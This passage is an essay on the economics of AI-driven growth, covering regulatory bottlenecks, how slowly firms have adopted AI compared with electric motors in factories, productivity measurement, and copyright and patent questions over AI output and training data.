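Driverless cars already work well in some cities, which makes it easier to tell where law, rather than technology, limits their use. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs paid robotaxis in several American cities. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have. Even so, in February 2026 New York's Governor Hochul dropped her plan to allow robotaxis in parts of the state, a month after proposing it.

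Federal safety standards assume that a car has a driver. A manufacturer that gets an exemption, for example to leave out the steering wheel, can sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Waymo avoids the limit by keeping the steering wheel. The rules that Dourado complained of can also change eventually. In 2025, President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban on supersonic flight over land, which was more than fifty years old.

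#### Construction

Construction may be the hardest sector for AI to speed up. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that American construction workers produced about 40% less value each in 2020 than in 1970. Slow permitting is part of the problem. California officials reported in 2023 that San Francisco took an average of 523 days to approve a housing project and another 605 to issue its building permits. Even if robots could build a house in a week, they would save only a few months, because approval and permits would still take about three years.

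Such rules may also discourage better building methods. Leonardo D'Amico and colleagues argued in 2024 that strict local rules keep projects small, which keeps builders small, and that small builders have little reason to invest in new technology. If they are right, the rules cause some of what looks like a technical limit on construction robots, and AI that designed better robots would not remove that part of the limit.

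### Demand for cures and demand for limits

The usual reply to Dourado is that people would not tolerate these rules once they could see what they were missing. If AI designed a drug that cured obesity or Alzheimer's disease, patients and their families would demand it, and politicians would make regulators approve it faster. In an online discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one reader replied that local opposition and excessive regulation matter when growth is 2% or 3%, but probably not when it is 20% or 30%. This argument holds only if rules reduce growth by a fixed number of percentage points rather than by a fixed share, and it assumes that growth could reach 20% under those rules.

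The history of AIDS drugs partly supports the reply. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 after a review of less than four months. Protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters the following year, and in 1992 the agency began to approve drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit. But these changes were exceptions to the normal process and left most of it in place. In the 2010s the average drug still took more than ten years to develop and approve.

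Drugs are also the most favourable case for loosening regulation. A dying patient knows which drug the regulator is holding up, and almost nobody gains from the delay. When a city refuses a building, the people who would have lived there usually never find out, while the neighbours who opposed it vote in the next local election. Licensed professionals are in a similar position to the neighbours, and patients and clients also tend to trust them. An alternative to their services might have to be far cheaper before enough customers organized to demand it.

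Public opinion currently favours more limits on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Hashim and colleagues mention another poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Someone can want AI to slow down and still want a particular cure as soon as possible, so the polls do not refute the reply to Dourado. They do suggest that demand for AI's products may not lead to demand for fewer rules on AI. Opponents of AI also have an easier route than going through Congress, since a county board can refuse a data centre with a few votes.

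### Which rules delay growth, slow it or cap it

The same rule can have different effects depending on how officials apply it and how long it lasts. The table gives the likeliest effect of each and the main harm it is meant to prevent:

| Rule | Likely effect on growth | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure and audit laws | Almost none | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI |
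| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Delay, or a slowdown if each model has to wait for the last | The same |
| Bounds on capability growth (SAFE AI Act) | Slowdown, or a ceiling if permanent and worldwide | The same |
| Grid queues and data-centre bans | Delay, or a slowdown if yearly connections stay fixed | Blackouts, higher electricity bills, pollution |
| Drug trials | Delay of about ten years for each drug | Harmful or useless drugs |
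| Driverless-car rules | Delay | Crashes, loss of driving jobs |
| Professional licensing | Slowdown, or a ceiling on output if the reserved work never shrinks | Bad treatment and bad advice |
| Land-use rules | Slowdown in construction, perhaps lasting | Crowding, noise, loss of views |

The case that a law protects output as well as people is strongest for the AI safety laws. Suppose that a major AI-driven cyberattack would cut American output by 5% for a year, and that audits reduced the annual chance of one by one percentage point. In a $30 trillion economy, the audits would be worth about $15 billion a year, far more than it could cost to audit a handful of companies. These numbers are invented, but the audits would still pay for themselves if they were a tenth as effective. The argument is weaker for limits on capability growth, because the output lost to them could be thousands of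 times larger than the cost of an audit.

Grid rules also protect output by helping to prevent blackouts, which stop the factories and offices that AI is supposed to make more productive. Drug trials prevent some harm to workers' health and help doctors learn which drugs work. Land-use rules mostly protect the comfort and property values of existing residents, which matters to them but does little for production.

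Licensing and land-use rules are the most likely to last. They have survived several waves of new technology, the people who benefit from them are well organized, and repealing them would take separate campaigns in fifty states and thousands of towns. Limits on AI capabilities could do more to prevent explosive growth, but Congress would have to pass them, and they would then have to keep political support while the potential gains from lifting them grew. Other countries would also have to adopt similar limits, or AI development could continue there.

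## How fast organizations have adopted AI

Most American businesses can use AI for most of their work without asking anyone's permission, yet about three-quarters do not use it. A firm that buys access to an AI system still has to decide who checks the results, which records the system may read and what staff will do in place of the work it takes over. These decisions can take far longer than the purchase. Economists who expect them to slow the adoption of AI usually give the electric motor as their first example.

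### Electric motors in old factories

Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, and factories installed their first electric motors within a few years. In 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared it with the slow effect of computers on productivity.

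A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through belts and long overhead shafts. Owners who switched to electricity at first kept the same building, the same order of work and most of the shafts and belts. Each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines in the order the work required, and one department could stop for changes without shutting down the rest.

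Few owners would rebuild a factory that still worked. Suppose an old mill makes a roll of cloth for $90 in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric mill could make it for $70, but the building and machines would add $25 a roll, for a total of $95. Someone starting from scratch would choose the new design, but an owner who has already paid for the old mill does better to run it until it wears out.

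Local government also contributed to the delay. David and Wright note that utilities had to escape regulation by towns and cities before they could build large regional networks, and that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

After growing by less than 1% a year for three decades, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity was only one cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had helped to make industrial labour 50% to 70% more expensive than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganize. Across the whole private economy, productivity rose by only about 2% a year.

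Electric motors took about 45 years to go from their first use in factories to general use. If AI spread at that pace, even a tenfold rise in output would mean average growth of far less than 30% a year.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

A firm often looks less productive while it reorganizes. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the J-curve in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), because measured productivity dips before it rises. Syverson explains the cause in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank. If a company pays employees to put up an office building, the national accounts count the building as output. But if it pays them to redesign its procedures, statisticians count their wages as a cost and record no output, even though the new procedures will be useful for years.

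Take a firm of 100 people that sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them work on redesigning its procedures around AI:

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| People redesigning procedures | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | $10 million | $9 million | $11.5 million |
| Measured output per person | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
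| Output if the redesign counted | $10 million | $10 million | $11.5 million |

Measured output per person falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the firm's actual improvement is at most 15%. Some of that 15% is a return on the $2 million the firm spent on the redesign, just as some of a factory's output is a return on its machines. Because the accounts don't record that spending as capital, the whole gain shows up as productivity.

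The dip would be much shallower for a whole economy, since firms don't all reorganize at once. If 5% of such firms began reorganizing each year, measured growth would be half a percentage point lower for two years, then about three-quarters of a point higher for most of the next two decades.

Syverson reports that with earlier technologies, national accounts may have understated productivity for well over a decade, by more than 10% in total. So weak productivity figures today are compatible with large gains from AI later. But for this mismeasurement, known as the J-curve, to make true growth of 30% appear as 2%, firms would have to go in a single year from spending nothing on unrecorded reorganization to spending 28% of the previous year's national output on it. Surveys of AI use show no sign of reorganization on that scale.

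### How many firms use AI, and how much

The most detailed figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to a large sample of American businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the share was about a quarter by December 2026, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

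These figures are not directly comparable with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and that it now asks about "any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

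Other estimates are much higher, mostly because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by each firm's number of employees, which raises the adoption rate because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) covers American employees.

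| Source | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | Firm uses AI in a business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% of firms |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Allen | Person uses generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executive says the firm uses AI | Published Feb 2026 | About 70% of firms |
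| Gallup | Employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | July–Sept 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup | Employee uses AI at work daily | July–Sept 2026 | 16% |

The last row is probably the best guide to how far work has changed. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

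Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that in late 2023 the share of firms using AI grew only about half as much over six months as firms had expected. Of businesses surveyed at the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Firms that keep meeting modest expectations are not obviously struggling to adopt AI, and many may not see enough use for it yet.

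### What firms have gained

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. More than 80% of the firms in the study by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95% of what American companies say about AI and productivity on calls with investors concerns future gains.

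Companies that increased their AI investment between 2018 and 2024 had about one percentage point more productivity growth a year, according to research by Tania Babina and colleagues described in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long 2026). AI may not have caused all of this difference, because well-run companies may both invest more in AI and grow faster for other reasons. Even if it did, and every firm that uses AI gained as much, national productivity growth would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, because those firms employ about a third of workers.

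Payroll records show some change in who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers with official pay records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible if firms have mostly responded by hiring fewer beginners. That is the easiest way to adjust because it leaves everyone else's job much as it was, just as factories could adopt electric motors while keeping their old shafts.

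### The national figures

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile. Over the full year, the increase was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

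Syverson estimates that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster pace lasted ten years, income per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise. But productivity grew even faster from 1995 to 2004, by nearly 3% a year, when companies were adopting computers and the internet.

AI probably did not start the recent improvement in productivity growth, which began when spending on AI was still small. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) finds that output per hour has grown by 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, with 1.3 points of that coming from giving workers more equipment and using equipment and staff more intensively. Total factor productivity, which should reflect better technology and organization, grew by 0.7% a year, compared with 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2% from 1996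 to 2004.

Some of the new equipment is in data centres, so building AI infrastructure may have raised output more than using AI has. A Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), finds that software, data centres and computer equipment have contributed meaningfully to American growth since 2025. Imports of chips and servers offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

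If AI were already raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. The evidence on this is mixed:

- The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.
- Li looked at four high-adoption sectors and found that only professional services added more to national productivity growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic. Information, finance and education did not.
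- Syverson found that sectors with more AI use had improved more, but the link was weak enough to be chance. It more than doubles if he leaves out retail, which uses little AI and improved a great deal.
- The economist Ernie Tedeschi, quoted by Axios, found that high-adoption sectors do have faster productivity growth, but that they already had it before the pandemic.

The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting early benefits at a few large companies outside the technology industry. All of these findings are consistent with AI having a small effect on productivity, but a large effect is hard to reconcile with the growth in total output. Li reports that output grew by 2.1% over the year to mid-2026, about a fourteenth of the rate that counts as explosive.

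### From one company's code to national output

Some firms have changed far more. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves.

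More code does not mean proportionally more software that customers want. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, talking to colleagues and testing. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the same work takes 73% of the time, so the programmer gets about 37% more done. If writing code took no time at all, the gain would be 43%. Soto and colleagues give this limit as a likely reason why experiments on single tasks find gains that national statistics don't show. The gain would be larger if AI also did the planning and testing, and Anthropic's engineers appear to be handing over some of that work.

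Programming is also a small part of the economy. American software developers earn roughly 1% of national income, so even a very large gain in their productivity adds little to national output until other industries change how they use the software.

The formula that Korinek and colleagues use gives a rough estimate of how much AI should have raised national productivity by now. With their mid-2026 diffusion share of 10% and the other values from their modest scenario, the total gain is less than 0.4%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, too small to detect in figures that move by more than a point from one quarter to the next.

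The statistics may also miss some gains. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts at half the price, the national accounts may record a fall in output unless the price index reflects the lower price.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Anthropic's case fits a distinction drawn by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses "invention" for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for products built with them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new kinds of firms, habits and laws. A company that invents AI, builds its own coding tools and employs people who understand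 both can go through all four stages in months. A hospital has to wait for someone else's product and then fit it into its routines, under safety rules that a software company does not face.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if its abilities improved quickly. By "normal" they meant that people and organizations would remain in control of how fast AI spread. They did not mean minor, since they also count electricity as a normal technology.

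In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, writing with Rishi Bommasani, still argued that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI's abilities will. They criticized two opposite views. The first, which they attributed to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and asks technology to fit around them. They wanted institutions to change a great deal and were founding a research organization to study how, so they regarded slow organizations as a problem people can work on rather than a permanent limit.

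The adoption data fit their position, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that until recently AI was not good enough to do most jobs. AI that can finish a day's work on its own is very new, and most of the surveys and productivity studies cover years when firms were adopting AI assistants. Seeing whether organizations stay slow as AI improves would separate the two explanations. There are several reasons to think they might speed up.

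### A billion users in four years

People have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, less than four years after its release. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used AI tools by late 2024, a faster rise than for personal computers or the internet at a similar stage. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) finds a longer trend in the same direction across 15 technologies in 166 countries, with newer technologies spreading after much shorter delays.

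The San Francisco Fed (2026) adds that research on neural networks dates from the 1940s and 1950s, so much of a delay like electricity's may already have passed. But this counts from invention, and scientists had also studied electricity for decades before the first power stations opened. Counted from the first product in wide use, AI is about four years old and well ahead of electricity at the same stage. Four years after the first power stations opened, electricity drove almost no factory machinery.

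Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a free chatbot is a much smaller step than buying a computer for a month's pay in the 1980s. They cite an estimate that 40% of adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Similarly, a factory owner could adopt electricity by installing lamps without changing how the factory made its goods. Individual use does help organizations later, because employees who know the tools need less training, but an insurer would still have to redesign its claims department.

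The share of American firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points in the year to December 2026. At that pace, it would reach 80% in about eight years, compared with the ten years electric motors took to go from 50% to 80% of factory power. But a firm can count as an AI user if someone in marketing drafts emails with it, whereas the motors were already doing the factories' main work.

### AI that does a whole job

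Besiroglu argued, against Clancy, that AI that could do whatever a person does might require far less reorganization than earlier machines did. Companies already know how to give a new accountant a login, a manager and a list of duties, and they could do the same for an AI accountant.

Replacing a technology without redesigning the work around it usually brings smaller gains. Factories that only swapped the steam engine for electric motors saved some energy but missed most of the benefit. Labour, however, is a much larger cost than power ever was in most factories. Suppose that wages make up 60% of a firm's costs and AI workers do half the work for a tenth of the pay. Costs would then fall by 27% without any redesign, which would be enough to make most owners act quickly.

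This reply depends on AI that can do whole jobs, including the parts nobody has written down. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Even at Anthropic, people still direct and review the coding. As long as that is true, each firm will still have to reorganize, because it has to work out how its staff will supervise AI. If the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks closes, the historical delays will be a much poorer guide to how quickly firms adopt AI.

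### How fast new firms replace old ones

Firms that will not reorganize can lose customers to firms that never had the old procedures. For example, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from more productive new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. Many of the new stores belonged to existing national chains, so old companies can also replace their own operations by opening new branches.

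The Business Dynamics Statistics, a Census dataset that tracks nearly all American employers, indicate roughly how fast new firms normally replace old ones. New firms make up about 8% of employers in a typical year, down from around 12% in the early 1980s, but most are tiny, and together they employ only about 2% of private-sector workers. About half close within five years, but because some of the survivors grow, each year's new firms still employ about four-fifths as many people after five years as they did at the start. At that rate, it would take about thirty years for new firms to employ half the workforce.

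Existing firms also grow and shrink. A little over a tenth of American jobs disappear each year as workplaces shrink or close, and a similar number appear elsewhere. Much of this turnover moves people between firms that work in similar ways, so the turnover rate overstates how quickly better methods could spread.

Counting workers may be misleading for firms that use AI instead. But if a single year's new firms employed 2% of workers, they would have to produce about 15 times as much per worker as the average firm to add 30% to national output. New firms are usually less productive than established ones. Firms run largely by AI might be quite different, though almost none exist yet.

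How fast new firms replace old ones will depend mostly on how much lower the new firms' costs are. In the cloth example, a newcomer with total costs of $95 a roll could not undercut an old mill that needed only $90 to keep running, so the old mill could last for decades. If AI cut the newcomer's total cost to $50, the old mill would have to rebuild or close as soon as the newcomer could supply the old mill's customers. Slow organizations would therefore stay in business for a long time if AI gave new firms a modest cost advantage, but would close quickly if the advantage were very large, unless a licence, a long contract or a public budget protected them from competition.

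## Who owns what AI produces

A new firm that runs on AI is worth building only if its owners can keep enough of what it earns. Economists call the share that an inventor or investor can keep "appropriability." Early inventors could often keep little. John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733, but British cloth-makers used it without paying him, and he spent most of what he earned on lawsuits. In Charles Jones's model, growth is slower when inventors' rewards are as low as Kay's were. AI revives the problem because courts have not settled who owns some of what AI makes, or whether developers may freely use the books and articles that their models are trained on.

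### Works and inventions with no human behind them

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years asking courts to recognize AI systems as authors and inventors. The US Copyright Office refused to register a picture for which he named a system called the Creativity Machine as the only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed that copyright law requires a human author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

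The appeals court did not decide whether Thaler could have claimed to be the author himself, because he had raised that argument too late. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since applicants can name the person who used the AI. That person must still have contributed enough to the work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), writing prompts is not enough with current technology, because prompts give too little control over the result. People can own what they add by editing or arranging AI material, and any of their own work that remains visible in it.

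A federal court case tests the rule on prompts. Jason Allen won an art competition in 2022 with a picture he made in the image generator Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts by his count. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that nobody can hold copyright in the machine-made image, and that Allen revised it only modestly. The case was still pending in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

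Thaler also applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court rejected the applications in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court did so in 2023. The European Patent Office and the higher courts of Australia and Germany also insisted on a human inventor. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention qualifies.

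The US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Under its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a person who uses AI can be the inventor only if they had a "specific, settled idea" of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan. A chemist who asks an AI system for a better battery and receives a finished design is therefore probably not its legal inventor. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the guidance does not change the law but encourages examiners to grant more patents.

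The Office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so a company could name the chemist and would probably get its patent. But if the company later sued a competitor for copying the battery, the competitor could demand the records of the chemist's conversations with the AI and ask the court to cancel the patent.

| What AI makes | Who owns it in the United States |
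|---|---|
| Goods, such as furniture or electricity | The owner of the factory and materials |
| Text, pictures or code made from prompts alone | Nobody holds copyright, so anyone may copy it once it is public |
| The same, with substantial human editing | The person who edited it, or their employer, owns the human part |
| An invention that a person conceived with AI's help | That person, or their employer, can patent it |
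| An invention that AI conceived alone | Nobody can patent it, but its holder can keep it secret |

Most national output belongs in the first row or consists of services that customers pay for as they use them, and its ownership is clear. The gaps matter for media, software and inventions, and other countries fill some of them differently. In 2023 a Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI image because the user had chosen the prompts and settings. A 1988 British law gives copyright in computer-generated works to whoever arranged for their creation, though the government has considered repealing that provision.

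### The books and articles that models learn from

In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over AI and copyright. He is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. Most of the 142 depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider why the defendant copied, how much, and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, for different reasons. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it turned them into something very different. But he held that the company had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought such training would often be illegal, since a model trained on books can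 flood the market with competing ones.

Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). If the company had lost at trial, the maximum penalty of $150,000 per book would have totaled more than $70 billion.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's copying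 was not fair use. The court stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so it was not generative. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the court's reasoning extends to generative AI. It might well reach a chatbot that summarizes the news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California and New York, where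 authors and publishers have brought most of the large cases.

The federal government has taken both sides on whether AI training is fair use. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some commercial training goes beyond fair use. President Trump dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now* reports that the Supreme Court has let her stay while she challenges the dismissal. In September 2026 the government told the court hearing the combined suits against OpenAI that it considers training fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that ROSS had also argued that fair use in AI training is "paramount" to national security. The Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

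Payments of this size would barely slow the largest developers. Butterick cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that investment in AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. If ten companies each paid $1.5 billion every year, the total would be 1.5% of $1 trillion. In the growth model with a constant burden on investment, that would lower growth from 30% to about 29.6%.

A smaller firm may close long before its case is decided. ROSS closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it and more than five years before the appeals court ruled. Copyright suits therefore seem more likely to reduce the number of AI companies than to stop the largest from training models. A ruling that developers need permission for every work would be an exception, because no company could negotiate with millions of authors. Training would then be delayed until Congress or the courts set up some form of collective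 payment.

### When invention still pays

An invention is worth making if the inventor's share of its value is larger than its cost. Weaker rights reduce the share, but AI also reduces the cost. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep only about 2% of the value that their innovations create. Suppose that an inventor keeps 4% with a patent and 1% without one, and that AI cuts the cost of research, but not of clinical trials, by 90%:

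| | Minor improvement | Software tool | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to society | $100 million | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Inventor keeps, with a patent | $4 million | $40 million | $800 million |
| Inventor keeps, without a patent | $1 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| Cost with human researchers | $5 million | $30 million | $700 million |
| Cost with AI | $0.5 million | $3 million | $520 million |

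AI makes the minor improvement and the tool profitable even without a patent. With human researchers, the tool is profitable only with a patent, and the minor improvement is never profitable. The drug needs a patent in either case, because $500 million of its cost goes to trials that AI does not make cheaper.

In Edwin Mansfield's *Patents and Innovation* (1986), drug companies said they would not have introduced about 65% of their new products without patents. The share was small in most other industries. A rule against patenting AI's inventions would therefore do the most harm in medicine. Companies can partly avoid such a rule by having a chemist work out and record a specific idea before testing it, but this would keep human researchers in a process that AI could otherwise run alone.

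AI also makes copying cheaper, which the table leaves out. If competitors could reproduce the software tool within days, its inventor might keep only 0.2% of its value, or $2 million, and would not spend $3 million to create it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider an extreme case in which some steps of innovation still need human researchers. If AI makes it much easier to take an innovator's customers, people may stop investing in those steps, and growth could slow or end. This is the clearest way weak ownership could limit growth, but it no longer applies once AI can do every step.

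### Doing without patents

Most manufacturers have never relied mainly on patents. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh's *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) surveyed 1,478 American research laboratories, which rated secrecy and getting to market first as effective for about half of their new products, and patents for about a third. The Copyright Office rejected a special new right for AI output for a similar reason. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), it thought AI developers already had enough incentive from rights in their software and machinery, outside funding and the advantages of being first.

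Countries without patent laws also innovated. Petra Moser compared nearly 15,000 exhibits from two nineteenth-century world's fairs in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005). Inventors from countries without patents concentrated on industries such as scientific instruments, where rivals struggled to work out how a product was made. Weak ownership appears to have affected what people invented more than how much they invented.

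AI could make secrecy and a head start less effective at protecting ideas. A system that can work out how a product was made by examining it leaves fewer secrets, and competitors with equally good AI need less time to catch up. Control of computing power may be a longer-lasting advantage. A rival that copies a design for a virtual engineer still needs chips and electricity to run a million of them, so a company that owns scarce data centres can profit from ideas it cannot protect, including other people's.

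Secrecy keeps companies from learning from each other's research, a problem that patents partly avoid because applicants have to publish how their inventions work. Suppose that five equally large companies do all of an economy's research and none can learn from the others. Each company would eventually reach a level of technology about 40% below what all five could reach by sharing, given the research returns that Erdil and Besiroglu use. This loss is large but happens only once, so it would delay the acceleration of growth without ending it.

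Too many patents could also be a problem. An AI system can produce thousands of variations on a design overnight, and a company could have employees study and adopt enough of them to file for patents in bulk. Later inventors would then need permission from many owners. If a product uses 100 patents and each owner has a 98% chance of agreeing to reasonable terms, the chance that all of them agree is 13%.

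Patents sometimes block later work. Galasso and Schankerman found in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015) that when a US court cancelled a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often on average. The effect came from fields such as computing and medical instruments and did not appear in drugs or chemicals. Other parts of patent law would limit the number of patents on AI-made inventions. Nobody can patent what is already public or obvious to a skilled worker in the field, and if every skilled worker has AI, many more inventions become obvious. Companies could also publish AI-made designs to stop others from patenting them. But examiners would have to apply these tests to far more applications. The US patent office receives roughly 600,000 a year, and applicants already wait about two years for a decision.

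### If the owners of AI earned most of the income

Workers' share of income falls in the more extreme scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 20%. The government then collects 26% of national income. If workers' share fell to 20%, the government could still collect 26% of national income by taxing owners at 25%. If it also had to replace half of the share that workers lost, it would need to tax owners at 50%.

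Support for such a tax would depend partly on growth. If total output had risen tenfold, workers receiving 20% of it would be, on average, more than three times as rich as before. But people who had lost their jobs would have much less than that average, and they could vote for the tax.

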